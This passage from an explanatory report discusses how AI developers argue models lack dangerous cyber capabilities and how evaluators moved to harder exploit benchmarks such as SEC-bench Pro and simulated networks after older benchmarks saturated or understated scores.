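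The developer would then state a margin, as Goemans and colleagues recommend, and explain how it chose the size. The early finds suggest that a few percentage points would be far too small. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds the useful practice of writing unresolved doubts into the argument itself. Doing this for a sample argument that a model could not help with new cyberattacks showed that the argument was incomplete.

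Few developers of leading models could pass such a test in December 2026, and OpenAI has already placed GPT-6 Astra above its "Critical" threshold. Arguing that a model lacks a capability is still useful for smaller models and for narrow claims, such as the one about attacking Linux from another computer. For the strongest models, developers have to base their arguments on their safeguards and on who gets access.

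### What evaluators have changed

Anthropic has been the most open about changing how it evaluates its models. Carlini and colleagues explain that Mythos Preview had mostly saturated the company's benchmarks, so they turned to searching for unknown flaws in real software. Cheng and colleagues add that when Anthropic announced the model, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for it, and that the company then worked with university researchers who were building new ones.

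Lee and colleagues built SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark of 344 known flaws in the Linux kernel and the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox, and they say OpenAI has adopted it for its newest models. For each flaw, the agent has to write an input that triggers it, without a fuzz harness. The best agent, running on GPT-5.5, solved 58%, while the open model GLM-5 solved 13, or about 4%. The work also turned up two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and Google paid $20,000 for an escape from its sandbox. The benchmark is much closer to real bug hunting than a capture-the-flag puzzle is, but each task still specifies which bug to trigger.

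The UK's AI Security Institute has made a similar change by using a simulated network with no planted way in. Meta had not done so by May 2026, when it used Cybench scores as evidence that Code World Model was safe to release.

Anthropic made its change because scores had become too high to be informative. In 2024, Google Project Zero had used Naptime to show that a badly designed test can make scores too low.
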